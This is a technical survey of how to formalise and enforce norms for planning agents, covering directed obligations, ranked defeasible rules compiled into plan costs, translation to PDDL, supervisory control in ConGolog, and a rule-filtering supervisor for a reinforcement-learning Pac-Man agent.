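Agent x owes agent y a delivery after action a is performed in situation s if and only if a is y paying x, or x already owed y the delivery in s and a is not x delivering to y, x cancelling with y, or y waiving the obligation: OwesDelivery(x, y, do(a, s)) ≡ a = pay(y, x) ∨ (OwesDelivery(x, y, s) ∧ a ≠ deliver(x, y) ∧ a ≠ cancel(x, y) ∧ a ≠ waive(y, x)).

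So x owes y a delivery after action a if and only if a was y's payment to x, or x already owed the delivery and a was not x delivering, x cancelling or y waiving. The order of the arguments matters, since a seller who performs waive(seller, buyer) is still obliged to deliver. Cancelling ends the duty to deliver but creates a duty to refund:

OwesRefund(x, y, do(a, s)) ≡ (a = cancel(x, y) ∧ OwesDelivery(x, y, s)) ∨ (OwesRefund(x, y, s) ∧ a ≠ refund(x, y) ∧ a ≠ waive(y, x)).

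The buyer's claim does not need its own fluent because, under Hohfeld's pairing of claims with duties, it is the same relation as the seller's duty. OwesDelivery can also represent the dishonest seller, since it can be true for two buyers at once.

The sale is harder to express with the accessibility relation of Kalala and colleagues. Their Oblg has no argument for a bearer or a counterparty, and they describe obligation-producing actions as creating obligations for the agent that performs them. But in the sale, the buyer pays and the seller acquires the duty. *Logical foundations of Smart Contracts* (2025), which translates contracts from the specification language Symboleo into the situation calculus, describes such actions as Kalala and colleagues do.

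The two axioms fail if the seller keeps the money and does nothing. Nobody has cancelled, so the refund never falls due. Omissions caused the same difficulty in Chisholm's example. We could add an action that marks when a deadline passes, but the axioms would still not make a late refund better than no refund.

### A sale with ranked rules

Claßen and Delgrande's conditionals can express that preference. Suppose that the seller has two steps after the payment in which to deliver and three in which to refund. Let p stand for pay(buyer, seller), and define two choices:

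- D = deliver(seller, buyer) + waive(buyer, seller)
- R = refund(seller, buyer) + waive(buyer, seller)

With the horizons of the 2021 paper, where ◇2 D means that D happens at one of the next two steps, the contract becomes:

1. p ⇒ (⊤; ◇2 D): if the buyer pays, then within two steps the seller delivers or the buyer waives the claim.
2. (p; not-◇2 D) ⇒ (⊤; ◇3 R): if the buyer pays and neither of these happens in time, then within three steps of the payment the seller refunds the money or the buyer waives the claim.

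If the buyer pays, complying with both rules requires D within two steps. This is compatible with rule 1's condition but not with rule 2's, so only rule 2 is exceptional, and R1 contains only that rule. The seller can still comply with rule 2 by refunding, so R2 is empty.

| Actions after the buyer pays | Rank |
|---|---|
| seller delivers | 0 |
| seller waits, buyer waives | 0 |
| seller waits, seller waits, seller refunds | 1 |
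| seller waits, seller waits, seller waits | 2 |
| buyer locks the gate, seller waits, seller refunds | 1 |
| buyer telephones, buyer telephones, seller delivers | 2 |

Both rules include the payment in their conditions, so they apply only at the step when the buyer pays. Unlike the duty to help in Chisholm's example, the duty to deliver does not arise again at every later step.

The first four ranks seem right, but the last two are unfair to the seller. A seller who finds the gate locked and returns the money has done nothing wrong. In the last course, the buyer uses up both steps before the seller has a turn.

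### Whose rank should rise?

A rank belongs to a whole course of action, and here both parties contribute to it. Assigning each step's rank to the agent who acts at that step would be worse. The buyer would be blamed for the seller's breach, because the payment is the only step with a rank above 0. It would be better to give each agent its own set of rules and compute a separate ranking from each set. Rules 1 and 2 would then count only against the seller, but the locked gate would still raise the seller's rank.

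The buyer should presumably have a duty not to interfere. Given some simple assumptions about agency and necessity, Lindahl's definition implies that if x owes it to y to see to F, then y owes it to x not to see to ¬F. A buyer who locks the gate therefore wrongs the seller. We can add a rule against locking the gate to the buyer's set of rules, but the seller also needs an excuse.

Suppose the excuse is written into rule 1 alone, so that the rule applies only if the buyer pays and does not lock the gate within two steps. The seller can then comply with both rules without delivering, by refunding the money after the buyer has locked the gate. Rule 2 is therefore no longer exceptional, and R1 is empty. Every breach now has rank 1, so if the gate stays open, keeping the money is no worse than refunding it.

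To restore the difference, we have to split rule 2 into one rule for an open gate and one for a locked gate. Only the rule for an open gate is exceptional. If the gate is open and the seller does not deliver, refunding has rank 1 and keeping the money has rank 2. If the buyer has locked the gate, refunding has rank 0 and keeping the money has rank 1. These ranks are correct, but the designer needs similar rules for every other way a buyer could prevent delivery.

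Some contract languages avoid this list by modelling what each party makes possible. In *Types of Rights in Interacting Two-Party Systems*, Pace and Schapachnik model two parties that have to synchronise on shared actions. If one party is obliged to perform a shared action, it must include that action in what it does, and the other party must offer a way to do it. A party that fails to do its part is in violation. For example, if delivery is a shared action, a buyer who does not offer a way to deliver is in violation, whatever the obstacle is.

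In *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023) record what each of two parties attempts at each step. A shared action succeeds only if both attempt it. In their example, two robots have to lift packages together and get a second chance if the first lift fails. If one robot tries twice and the other never helps, the contract is violated, although the first robot did all it could. An obligation to lift is judged only by the joint result, whichever robot has the obligation, so Kharraz and colleagues add a definition of blame and count the violations that each party causes. In the situation calculus, by contrast, a history contains no failed attempts unless the designer adds actions for attempts, such as trying to deliver.

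Some obligations fall on two agents together. In Sergot's example, it may be obligatory that one of two neighbours put up a boundary fence, though neither is individually obliged to do so. If there is still no fence at the end of the year, one of them should have acted, but the rule does not belong in either neighbour's own set of rules.

### Rules that depend on someone else's action

Claßen and Delgrande read a rule's condition as something the agent is committed to. This does not fit rule 1, because the seller is not committed to the buyer's payment and cannot decide whether it happens. The calculation still works if we read the condition as "if δ is going to happen".

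D also contains an action by the buyer, which creates a more practical problem. If the buyer waives the claim, waiting for the waiver has rank 0, just as delivery does. A planner that searches for the best course and treats every action as the seller's could therefore return a plan in which the seller waits for a waiver. Golog's choice operator + does not specify which agent makes the choice.

Multi-agent versions of the situation calculus can express this distinction. Raymond Reiter extended the formalism so that several actions can occur at once, and Giuseppe De Giacomo, Yves Lespérance and Adrian Pearce used it to describe games in which several agents choose moves. It can then express what an agent can guarantee whatever the others do. A seller who can act first can guarantee rank 0 by delivering, but cannot guarantee a waiver. Once the buyer has locked the gate, the best rank the seller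 can guarantee under the original two rules is 1, by refunding. It seems fair to blame the seller only for ranks worse than the best one it could have guaranteed.

### Repairs in contract languages

Contract languages usually attach the remedy to the duty directly. In CL, the language that Prisacariu and Schneider (2011), in *A Dynamic Deontic Logic for Complex Contracts*, designed for electronic contracts, O_C(α) means that α is obligatory and that clause C applies if the agent does not do α. The sale becomes

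[pay] O_C(deliver), where C is an obligation to refund.

In Prisacariu and Schneider's contract logic CL, an obligatory action can combine choices, sequences and simultaneous actions. The logic is decidable, so a program can in principle settle any question about what follows from a contract. But the obligation operator has no index for a party, and an obligation falls due at once unless the designer adds temporal operators. Repairs also come after the violation, which suits refunds but not the gentle murder puzzle. Prisacariu and Schneider acknowledge that CL does not capture the wording of such puzzles.

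Kharraz and colleagues have both repairs and parties. In their notation the sale is

⟨pay⟩ (O_seller(deliver) ▶ O_seller(refund)),

where ▶ introduces the repair. With only two parties, the counterparty is simply the other one, although the language has no special action for waiving a claim. They also compare courses of action numerically by the repairs that each one requires. Of the formalisms described here, this comes closest to combining directed obligations with a ranking. The difference is that the designer specifies which repair follows which breach, whereas Claßen and Delgrande sort separate rules by how exceptional they are.

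Claims also help the counterparty plan. A buyer who is owed a vase on Friday can arrange for flowers to be delivered on Saturday. Dong, Doder and colleagues, in the 2023 volume edited by Maranhão and colleagues, give the example of a patient who has a right to know some test results and can therefore plan to choose a treatment after receiving them. They observe that deontic logicians have hardly ever combined the theory of rights with reasoning about what to do.

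## Building the rules into the agent's own planning

A planner uses axioms about what actions do to search for a sequence of actions that makes a goal true. It cannot sort rules by how exceptional they are. Claßen and Delgrande therefore sort the rules once, in advance, and write the result into the action theory as ordinary axioms, so the planner only has to keep a number low.

### A running total

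The number is the value of a new fluent, ideal(s). The fluents so far have been true or false, but this one is a function whose value is a whole number. Despite its name, higher values are worse. Two axioms govern it:

- ideal(S0) = 0
- ideal(do(a, s)) = ideal(s) + bad(a, s)

The term bad(a, s) measures how bad it is to do action a in situation s. It is never negative, so the total never falls. The remaining task is to write an axiom that sets bad(a, s) equal to the rank of the action.

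An axiom of this kind may mention only the action a and the current situation s. But an action's rank depends on whether the action complies with a set of rules, and the formula for that, Do(M(Ri), s, do(a, s)), mentions two situations. The operator C turns a program into a formula of the right form:

| Program | C[program, a, s] |
|---|---|
| α | a = α |
| φ?; δ | φ[s] ∧ C[δ, a, s] |
| πv.δ | ∃v. C[δ, a, s] |
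| not-δ | ¬C[δ, a, s] |
| δ1 + δ2 | C[δ1, a, s] ∨ C[δ2, a, s] |
| δ1 × δ2 | C[δ1, a, s] ∧ C[δ2, a, s] |

For example, the program for picking up something dusty, πx. (Dusty(x)?; pickup(x)), becomes ∃x. Dusty(x, s) ∧ a = pickup(x). Claßen and Delgrande prove that C[δ, a, s] is true exactly when doing a in s is a way of executing δ. For a single action α, the proof uses only the foundational axiom that do(a, s) = do(α, s) implies a = α.

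The axiom for bad then follows a fixed pattern. Let δ0, δ1 and so on be the programs M(R0), M(R1) and so on. The axiom has one line for each rank i:

b = i ∧ C[δi, a, s] ∧ ¬C[δj, a, s] for every j < i

It equates "bad(a, s) = b" with the disjunction of these lines, so an action has badness i if it complies with Ri and with no earlier set.

### The gentle murder as an axiom

For Forrester's two rules, the sorting gave M(R0) ≡ not-m, M(R1) ≡ not-m + g and M(R2) ≡ ⊤, where m is murdering Jones and g is murdering him gently. Applying C to m gives ∃y. a = murder(jones, y), or Murder(a) for short. Applying it to g gives ∃y. HasAspect(y, gently) ∧ a = murder(jones, y), or Gentle(a) for short. The three lines are:

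1. *Rank 0.* C[not-m, a, s] is ¬Murder(a), and there is no earlier set to exclude. The line is b = 0 ∧ ¬Murder(a).
2. *Rank 1.* C[not-m + g, a, s] is ¬Murder(a) ∨ Gentle(a). Excluding R0 adds ¬¬Murder(a), which is Murder(a). Together these leave only the gentle murders, so the line is b = 1 ∧ Gentle(a).
3. *Rank 2.* C[⊤, a, s] is ∃a′. a = a′, which is always true. Excluding R1 adds ¬(¬Murder(a) ∨ Gentle(a)), so the line is b = 2 ∧ Murder(a) ∧ ¬Gentle(a).

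The finished axiom is

bad(a, s) = b ≡ (b = 0 ∧ ¬Murder(a)) ∨ (b = 1 ∧ Gentle(a)) ∨ (b = 2 ∧ Murder(a) ∧ ¬Gentle(a)).

It contains no rules, levels or defeasible arrows. Any program that can reason with a basic action theory can use it.

### Remembering the previous action

Chisholm's rules concern pairs of actions, but the axiom for bad may refer only to the next action and the current situation. Claßen and Delgrande bridge the gap with memory fluents. For each one-action program γ that comes first in a pair, Did[γ](s) means that the agent's last action was a way of doing γ:

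- ¬Did[γ](S0)
- Did[γ](do(a, s)) ≡ C[γ, a, s]

The operator C then needs one more clause: C[γ; δ, a, s] = Did[γ](s) ∧ C[δ, a, s]. That is, the action a completes the pair γ; δ if the last action was a way of doing γ and a is a way of doing δ.

The sorting gave M(R0) ≡ t; h, where t is telling and h is helping. The line for rank 0 is therefore b = 0 ∧ Did[tell](s) ∧ a = help. The program M(R1) is (⊤; h) + (not-t; ⊤), so an action complies with R1 if it is helping or if the last action was something other than telling. Excluding the pairs that comply with R0 leaves the pairs that did not begin with telling. Every remaining pair has rank 2. After simplification, the axiom has three lines, which give bad(a, s) the value

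- 0 if Did[tell](s) is true and a is helping;
- 1 if Did[tell](s) is false;
- 2 if Did[tell](s) is true and a is anything other than helping.

On the best course, telling and then helping, the axioms give these values from S0:

1. In S0, ideal is 0 and Did[tell] is false.
2. The agent tells the neighbour. Because Did[tell](S0) is false, the second line applies and the badness is 1. Now ideal is 1 and Did[tell] is true.
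3. The agent helps. The first line applies, the badness is 0, and ideal stays at 1.

The ranking gives this course 0, not 1. The difference arises because any first action has badness 1, since nobody can have told the neighbour before S0. Every plan with at least one action has the same extra 1, so the order among such plans does not change. The extra 1 would matter to a designer who accepted only plans with a total of 0, because no plan containing an action would qualify. Adding a line that gives every action in S0 a badness of 0, and restricting the other lines to later situations, would remove it.

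The problem is more serious in the 2021 sequel, where Claßen and Delgrande write Did(not-tell) instead of the 2020 axiom's ¬Did[tell]. Both Did(tell) and Did(not-tell) start out false, so none of the three lines is true of the first action. But bad is a function and must have a value, so the axioms contradict each other. The same extra line would fix this.

Another side effect is that a promise adds nothing to a plan's total until the next action. A plan that ends with telling the neighbour has the same total as one that ends with reading, because the plan stops before the agent can fail to help. A designer can prevent this by requiring every plan to end with a "stop" action, which completes the last pair.

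### A horizon of three steps

For rules that let the agent help within k steps, the sequel gives the axiom for k = 3. It replaces Did(tell) with a fluent that is true if either of the last two actions was telling, and Did(not-tell) with one that is true if either was any other action. The printed axiom gives the wrong result for "tell, wait, help", a sequence that complies with every rule. Waiting gets a badness of 2 because the agent has told the neighbour and is not helping, even though it still has a step left. When the agent then helps, both new fluents are true, so the axiom gives helping a badness of both 0 and 1.

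The trouble is that nobody can know whether the agent has kept its promise until the third action. A version that waits until then needs a fluent Told(s), meaning that the action before last was telling, with the axiom Told(do(a, s)) ≡ Did[tell](s). The badness of an action is then:

- 0 if Told(s) is true and either the last action or a is helping;
- 1 if Told(s) is false;
- 2 if Told(s) is true and neither the last action nor a is helping.

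This adds 1 for each of the first two actions, which again leaves the order of longer plans unchanged.

### When the total matches the ranks

Claßen and Delgrande state one theorem for rules about single actions and one for rules about pairs of actions. According to both, the extended action theory entails ideal(σ) = d if and only if the ranks along the history σ add up to d. (The printed sum covers all pairs of earlier and later situations, but it has to mean only those one step apart, or two for rules about pairs of actions, because no others have a rank.) Apart from the extra 1 at the start, the theorems seem right if two conditions hold, which Claßen and Delgrande introduce beforehand but do not repeat in the theorems.

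- *Situation independence.* A given sequence of actions has the same rank wherever the agent starts it. This holds if no rule contains a test on a fluent.
- *Determinacy.* For each rule and each subset of the rules, the theory entails either that the rule is exceptional for that subset or that it is not. This holds if the theory is consistent and the rules test only for aspects, such as gentleness.

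All the examples in the 2020 paper meet both conditions. But many useful rules, such as the first-aid rules and the rule to dust a shelf if it is dusty, test fluents. So the theorems do not cover the rules that keep a positive duty from returning at every step.

The dusting rule, (Dusty(shelf)?; ⊤) ⇒ dust(shelf), shows what can go wrong. Leaving a dusty shelf alone has rank 1 and leaving a clean one alone has rank 0, so the ranks depend on the situation. Suppose the designer sorts the rules in S0 and the shelf is dusty there. Then the rule is not exceptional and R1 is empty. The resulting axiom gives badness 0 if the shelf is clean or the robot dusts it, and 1 otherwise. These values happen to be right in every situation.

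But if the shelf is clean in S0, the robot cannot execute the rule's condition there. The rule is then exceptional at every level, and the sorting never reaches an empty set. When the shelf later gets dusty, leaving it alone complies with none of the sets, so bad has no value. One could sort the rules separately for every combination of test results and put each outcome under its own condition, but ten independent tests would require 1,024 sortings.

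If the initial theory leaves open whether the shelf is dusty, determinacy fails. The method then treats the rule as not exceptional, because the theory does not entail that it is exceptional. Claßen and Delgrande set such ignorance aside. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) handles it by letting the agent's beliefs determine which conditional norms apply. The agent then chooses the decision that minimises the violations of weighted norms.

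### A planner at work

Suppose that a book stands behind the vase on a high shelf, and the robot's goal is to have the book. It can take the book once it has moved the vase, or from the top of a ladder, which it first has to fetch and climb. Leaving out the manner of every action except moving the vase, the axiom for having the book is

HasBook(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = take ∧ (VaseMoved(s) ∨ OnLadder(s))) ∨ HasBook(s).

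The vase rules compile the same way as Forrester's, so moving the vase has badness 1 if the robot is gentle and 2 if it isn't. The other actions in this task have badness 0.

| Plan | Number of actions | Badness of each action | Final value of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| move the vase, but not gently; take the book | 2 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| move the vase gently; take the book | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| fetch the ladder; climb it; take the book | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

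A planner that minimises the number of actions moves the vase and treats all ways of moving it as equal, while one that minimises ideal fetches the ladder. Because the total never falls, a planner that has found the gentle plan, with a total of 1, can abandon any unfinished plan whose total has already reached 1.

Minimising ideal alone does not penalise needless actions, so waiting a hundred times before fetching the ladder also has a total of 0. Counting the actions as well fixes this, but the weights matter. If each action adds 1 plus its badness, the three plans have totals of 4, 3 and 3, so fetching the ladder only ties with moving the vase gently. If each action adds 1 plus ten times its badness, the totals are 22, 12 and 3. If the weight on badness is larger than the length of any plan under consideration, length only breaks ties in badness.

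Planners that are not given a rule often reach the goal but violate the rule. *NormAct* (2026) tested three planners for embodied agents on tasks in which an unstated social norm applied. Without a hint, the planners achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In 779 of 1,650 trials, they reached the goal and violated the norm. Naming the general category of the norm raised compliance to 43.9%. But the most common error without a hint was failing to recognise which norm was relevant. Compiled axioms would not help with that, because someone has to write the rule first.

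### When the goal requires a violation

If there is no ladder, the best plan that achieves the goal is to move the vase gently, so the robot will do that. Leaving the book where it is would violate no rules, but it would not achieve the goal of getting the book. Speck (2022) points out in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* that classical planning treats the goal as a hard constraint. The compiled rules only rank the plans that achieve the goal, so if every such plan involved a murder, the planner would still look for the plan with the gentlest murder.

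This may be acceptable for a vase, since an owner who asks for the book may prefer to have the vase moved carefully, but it is not acceptable for murder. The ranks do not distinguish the two cases, because a gentle murder and a gentle move both have rank 1. The method also cannot compare how much the goal matters with how bad the violation is.

One option is to let the agent give up a goal. In *oversubscription planning*, which Speck also studies, the agent has many goals of different value and may not have the resources to achieve them all. A designer could treat violations as the limited resource. With a budget of 0, the robot leaves the book on the shelf, and with a budget of 1 it moves the vase gently. The designer still has to choose the budget, and because ranks do not measure how serious a violation is, the same budget would have to apply to violations involving vases and to murders.

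Another option is to give each rule its own penalty. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) does this for a self-driving agent subject to traffic regulations and cultural norms, so that the agent can break some rules when the stakes are high. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) instead uses norms to constrain plans.

### How large the axioms become

The material form of each rule is a choice between two programs, so multiplying out the forms of n rules, as in the worked examples, can produce 2^n terms. Thirty rules could produce more than a billion, although many terms usually cancel, as they did in the Forrester and Chisholm examples.

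The axiom for bad does not require this step. The operator C can translate a joint action one rule at a time, so the formula for a set of rules grows in proportion to the number of rules. Since each set Ri contains the next, an action that fails to comply with one set also fails to comply with all earlier ones. The line for rank i therefore needs to rule out compliance only with the set just before Ri, and the whole axiom grows at most with the square of the number of rules.

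Testing which rules are exceptional takes the most computation. For rules without objects or quantifiers, it amounts to checking whether a formula of propositional logic is satisfiable, and every known method for this takes exponential time in the worst case. Since the one-action programs form a Boolean algebra, Claßen and Delgrande suggest borrowing techniques from propositional logic, such as ordered binary decision diagrams. These represent a formula as a series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and merge parts that lead to the same answers. For the murder rules, the first question could be whether the action is a murder of Jones. If it isn't, the badness is 0. If it is, a second question, whether the murder is gentle, decides between 1 and 2.

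Once someone has built a diagram for M(R) × δ, the test is immediate. The agent can execute the program unless every path ends in "false". The designer must add the facts that connect the questions, such as that a gentle murder is a murder and that no action is both helping and telling. Otherwise the diagram would count impossible actions as ways of complying.

Scheck, Niveau and Zanuttini (2021) warn in *Knowledge Compilation for Nondeterministic Action Languages* that a decision diagram can be exponentially larger than the action description it replaces, so the conversion may not be worthwhile. Adding a rule also means sorting and compiling again, which is a nuisance if people keep adding exceptions.

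### Translation to a planning language

Most efficient planners take their input in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from the first International Planning Competition in 1998. Claßen and Delgrande expect that these planners could use compiled rules, because PDDL has known connections to the situation calculus. In *Exploiting Procedural Domain Control Knowledge in State-of-the-Art Planners* (2007), Baier, Fritz and McIlraith set a precedent by taking procedural advice about how to build a plan and compiling it into PDDL, so that any compatible planner can use it.

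The version of PDDL determines how much of an action theory can be translated. In *On the Relative Expressiveness of ADL and Golog*, Röger, Helmert and Nebel (2008) show that successor state axioms of any form can be translated into ADL, a widely supported part of PDDL. Substituting each action into the axiom gives a conditional effect of that action. For example, the axiom for Did[tell] becomes an effect of telling that makes the fluent true and an effect of every other action that makes it false.

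The initial state is the main obstacle. ADL requires a complete list of the facts that are true initially, and Röger and colleagues prove that leaving even one one-place predicate unspecified makes a general translation impossible. This affects action aspects because Claßen and Delgrande assert only that a suitable manner exists for every set of aspects, whereas a PDDL task has to list every manner. Covering every combination of n aspects takes 2^n manners.

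ADL also has no numeric variables, so ideal needs a richer version of PDDL, with numbers or action costs. Constant costs are enough for the vase, because one can split moving it into a gentle action that costs 1 and another that costs 2. Chisholm's rules need costs that depend on the state, because helping costs 0 if the agent has just told the neighbour and 1 if it has not. According to Speck, most classical planners do not support such costs. They rely on heuristics, which are estimates of the remaining distance to the goal, and good heuristics that take these costs into account are hard to design.

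A designer could split every action into two copies, one for just after telling and one for other times, each with a constant cost. But each further memory fluent can double the number of copies. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of State-Dependent Action Costs* (Speck, Borukhson and colleagues, 2021) shows that a translation can keep both the task and the plans within polynomial size if the cost is computable in polynomial time, as *bad* is for rules without quantifiers. No general translation can keep the task within polynomial size while letting plans grow only linearly. Speck instead supports such costs directly with *symbolic search*, which uses decision diagrams to process whole sets of states at once and needs no heuristic. In Speck's experiments, it compared well with other methods of finding the lowest-cost plan.

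Neither of Claßen and Delgrande's papers reports an implementation or an experiment, so the evidence that the method would work in practice comes from related systems. In *PLATAS*, Claßen, Röger and colleagues (2011) connected a version of Golog to the PDDL planner Fast Downward and tested it on a simulated robot that delivers letters in an office building. The system completed all 180 tasks within the limit of 300 seconds each when it used the external planner, but only 63, and none of the tasks with 16 letters, when it used Golog's own search, which tries possibilities blindly. The tests involved no norms, but finding the plan with the lowest total is harder than finding any plan, so an agent with compiled rules would probably need an external planner even more.

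*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes the most closely related working prototype. A user supplies a planning problem and general principles such as beneficence or privacy, and a language model proposes specific ethical rules. The user edits these and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The system then turns the rules into PDDL action costs, runs Fast Downward, and displays the resulting plan beside the one the planner finds without the rules. In an earlier evaluation of the method, the language model generated code successfully in 82.2% of cases, so a person still has to check it. The action costs also depend on the user's ratings, so a user who wants the robot to move the vase gently when it has to move it at all must choose ratings that produce this order of preference, whereas Claßen and Delgrande's sorting would derive it from the two rules.

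## Ranking, forbidding or supervising: other ways to hold an agent to rules

Ranking leaves every action open to the agent, even murder if no other plan reaches the goal. A designer who finds this unacceptable can remove forbidden actions from the agent's options. Methods of doing this differ mainly in what happens when no permitted option is left.

### Making an action impossible

The simplest way to enforce a prohibition is to write it into the action's precondition axiom. For the robot that ought not to move the vase, the axiom could be

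Poss(move(x, y), s) ≡ GripperEmpty(s) ∧ x ≠ vase,

where y is the manner of the move. The planner then never considers moving the vase. If there is a ladder, it uses the ladder to reach the book behind the vase.

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) uses preconditions this way in a delivery example. A driver can take a road only if it is open. For roads to one location, the weather must also be good and the shipment must not be express. A closed road is a physical obstacle, whereas the extra conditions are there because breaking them would probably violate the required quality of service. The axiom treats both kinds of condition alike, so if a driver took an express shipment to that location anyway, the resulting history would be impossible according to the theory.

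This is a problem for the gentleness rule. Suppose there is no ladder and the owner needs the vase moved. The axiom excludes every way of moving it, so there is no possible situation in which the robot has moved the vase, gently or otherwise. The gentleness rule then has nothing to apply to, and the planner finds no plan.

The designer could instead make only gentle moves possible. But then moving the vase gently is as acceptable as leaving it alone, and a planner that prefers short plans will move it even when there is a ladder. Adding the precondition that no ladder is available fixes this case but not the general problem, because a precondition may refer only to the current situation. Whether there is another way to get the book depends on all the situations the robot could reach later, so the designer has to foresee each alternative.

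Preconditions suit rules that no goal should ever override, such as a ban on murder, because they leave the agent no fallback. A designer could use them to make murder impossible and still rank the ways of moving a vase.

### A supervisor that restricts as little as possible

Some actions are harmless in themselves but lead to situations where nobody can prevent a violation. A babysitter can keep a child indoors after rain but cannot stop the child from getting muddy once outside. This example comes from *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012), which adapts a theory of supervisory control that Wonham and Ramadge developed for simpler systems, most of them with finitely many states.

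Their framework uses two programs. One describes everything the agent might do, and the other, the specification, describes what the supervisor wants to allow. If the supervisor can block any action, it only has to restrict the agent to the courses of action that both programs allow, much as Claßen and Delgrande's × does, and steer it away from dead ends. Supervision is harder when some actions are *uncontrollable*, meaning that the supervisor cannot block them. Whether an action is uncontrollable may depend on the situation.

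A set of courses is *controllable* if no uncontrollable action can take the agent outside it. More exactly, suppose the agent has carried out the first part of a course in the set, and the agent's program allows an uncontrollable action next, as part of some course it could complete. The set must then contain a course that continues with that action.

The *maximally permissive supervisor* allows the union of all controllable sets of courses that both programs allow. This union is itself controllable, because any course the agent has begun comes from a set that already contains the necessary continuations. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this supervisor always exists and is unique, and that no other supervisor enforcing the specification can allow more.

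In their main example, an agent repeatedly picks up an available object, uses it any number of times, repairs it if it breaks, and finally discards it. The specification allows each object to break at most once. If the supervisor could prevent breakages, the agent could keep using an object after repairing it. A supervisor that cannot prevent them has to make the agent discard each object right after repairing it, because any further use might break it again. Simply lifting the restriction on uncontrollable actions instead would leave this agent's behavior unchanged.

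The supervisor can also end up forbidding everything. Their abstract example can be adapted to the vase. Suppose that the robot can either sweep the floor or dust the shelf, and that it may knock over the vase while dusting, which is uncontrollable. If the vase must never fall, the supervisor allows only sweeping. If dusting is the robot's only task, the supervisor allows nothing. The claim that a supervisor always exists is therefore weaker than it seems, because a supervisor that blocks every action also counts.

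### Which programs it covers

The method applies to programs in ConGolog, an extension of Golog that lets programs run concurrently. These programs can contain the loops that Claßen and Delgrande leave out, so a specification can require that the robot never knock over the vase during a task of any length, rather than only within the first k steps.

The programs have to be *situation-determined*, meaning that the actions so far determine what remains of the program. If a program allows either "knock, then open" or "knock, then wait", one cannot tell from the situation after the knock which of the two the agent chose. The program "knock, then either open or wait" allows the same sequences of actions, but leaves only one possible remainder after the knock. If a program is not situation-determined, one can always fix this by adding actions that record the agent's choices.

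Infinite sets of courses are a greater practical problem, because there may be no finite program that describes the supervisor. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore define an operator that decides during execution. It blocks a controllable action if the agent could follow it with a sequence of uncontrollable actions that the specification excludes, so it must look ahead at every step. If the domain has only finitely many objects, they expect one could compute the whole supervisor in advance.

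An agent that learns about its surroundings while acting needs a different definition of a supervisor. Suppose the robot must carry a tray down one of two passages. One contains a vase that the robot might knock over, but the robot does not know which. The original definition allows only the passage without the vase, which the robot cannot identify. *Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus*, by Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, gives an abstract example with this structure and defines a single supervisor based on what the agent knows. This supervisor blocks both passages. If the robot's program includes looking first, the supervisor can allow the safe passage once the robot has looked. Any action that the agent does not know to be controllable counts as uncontrollable.

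None of this helps once the agent has broken a rule. A specification only includes or excludes a course of action, much as standard deontic logic only divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable. If the specification excludes moving the vase, no acceptable course remains after the robot has moved it. Allowing gentle moves avoids this, but then the specification ranks leaving the vase alone no higher than moving it gently.

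### Filtering the choices of a trained agent

Both of these methods assume that someone can write down what the agent's actions do. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in each state, and the result is a *policy* for choosing actions. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, leave the trained policy alone and add a module that checks its options. At each step the module works as follows:

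1. It receives the current state and a list of possible actions.
2. It translates them, together with the rules, into a defeasible deontic logic, in which specific rules can override general ones.
3. A theorem prover works out which actions the rules forbid or require.
4. The module removes the actions that do not comply, and the policy chooses the best of the rest.

They tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player wins by eating all the food pellets in a maze. Ghosts kill the player on contact, but after the player eats a "power pellet" they become scared and the player can eat them for 200 points each. The player ought not to eat any ghosts in the "vegan" version, and ought not to eat the blue ghost in the "vegetarian" version.

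The player has only five actions, moving in the four directions and stopping, so the designers had to add rules for when an action counts as eating a ghost. For example, moving north *counts as* eating a ghost if a scared ghost is close enough to reach the same cell. These rules are deliberately cautious because the ghost's next move is unknown.

A first round of 100 games per test produced no violations by a vegan player whose policy had learned to hunt ghosts. The larger tests in Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, are more informative. They trained the agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000. The results for the ghost-hunting policy were:

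| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0 | 0.79 |
| vegan, and keep away from power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 | 0 |
| vegan, and keep out of the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175.0 | 0 | 0 |

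The vegan rule reduced the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43 and hardly affected how often the player won. The score fell, mostly because the player did not get the points for the uneaten ghosts. The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions, so checking every move was practical in this small game.

The last two rows show how adding a filter can hurt the performance of a policy trained without it. The player can win without eating power pellets, but it rarely won when the supervisor kept it away from them. The policy kept ranking a blocked move first, and its second choice was sometimes to stop, so the player could stand still until a ghost caught it. In the last row, winning was impossible because some of the food was in the forbidden areas.

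### When every move breaks a rule

The remaining violations in the vegan game arose because the player was trapped, usually in a narrow passage with a scared ghost on each side. Neufeld and colleagues prove that there are only two kinds of position in which every move breaks the vegan rule. The supervisor checks one move at a time, so it does not prevent the player from entering such a passage. The maximally permissive supervisor would prevent this if it had a model that treated the ghosts' moves as uncontrollable actions, but there might be no entirely safe course through the maze.

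When no action complies, the normative supervisor chooses a "lesser evil". It scores each action by subtracting the number of applicable rules the action violates from the number it complies with, and keeps the actions with the highest score. This correctly ranks moving the vase gently above moving it roughly. A gentle move breaks the prohibition but complies with the gentleness rule, so it scores 0, while a rough move breaks both and scores −2. But like a count of numbered violations, the score doesn't reflect how serious each violation is.

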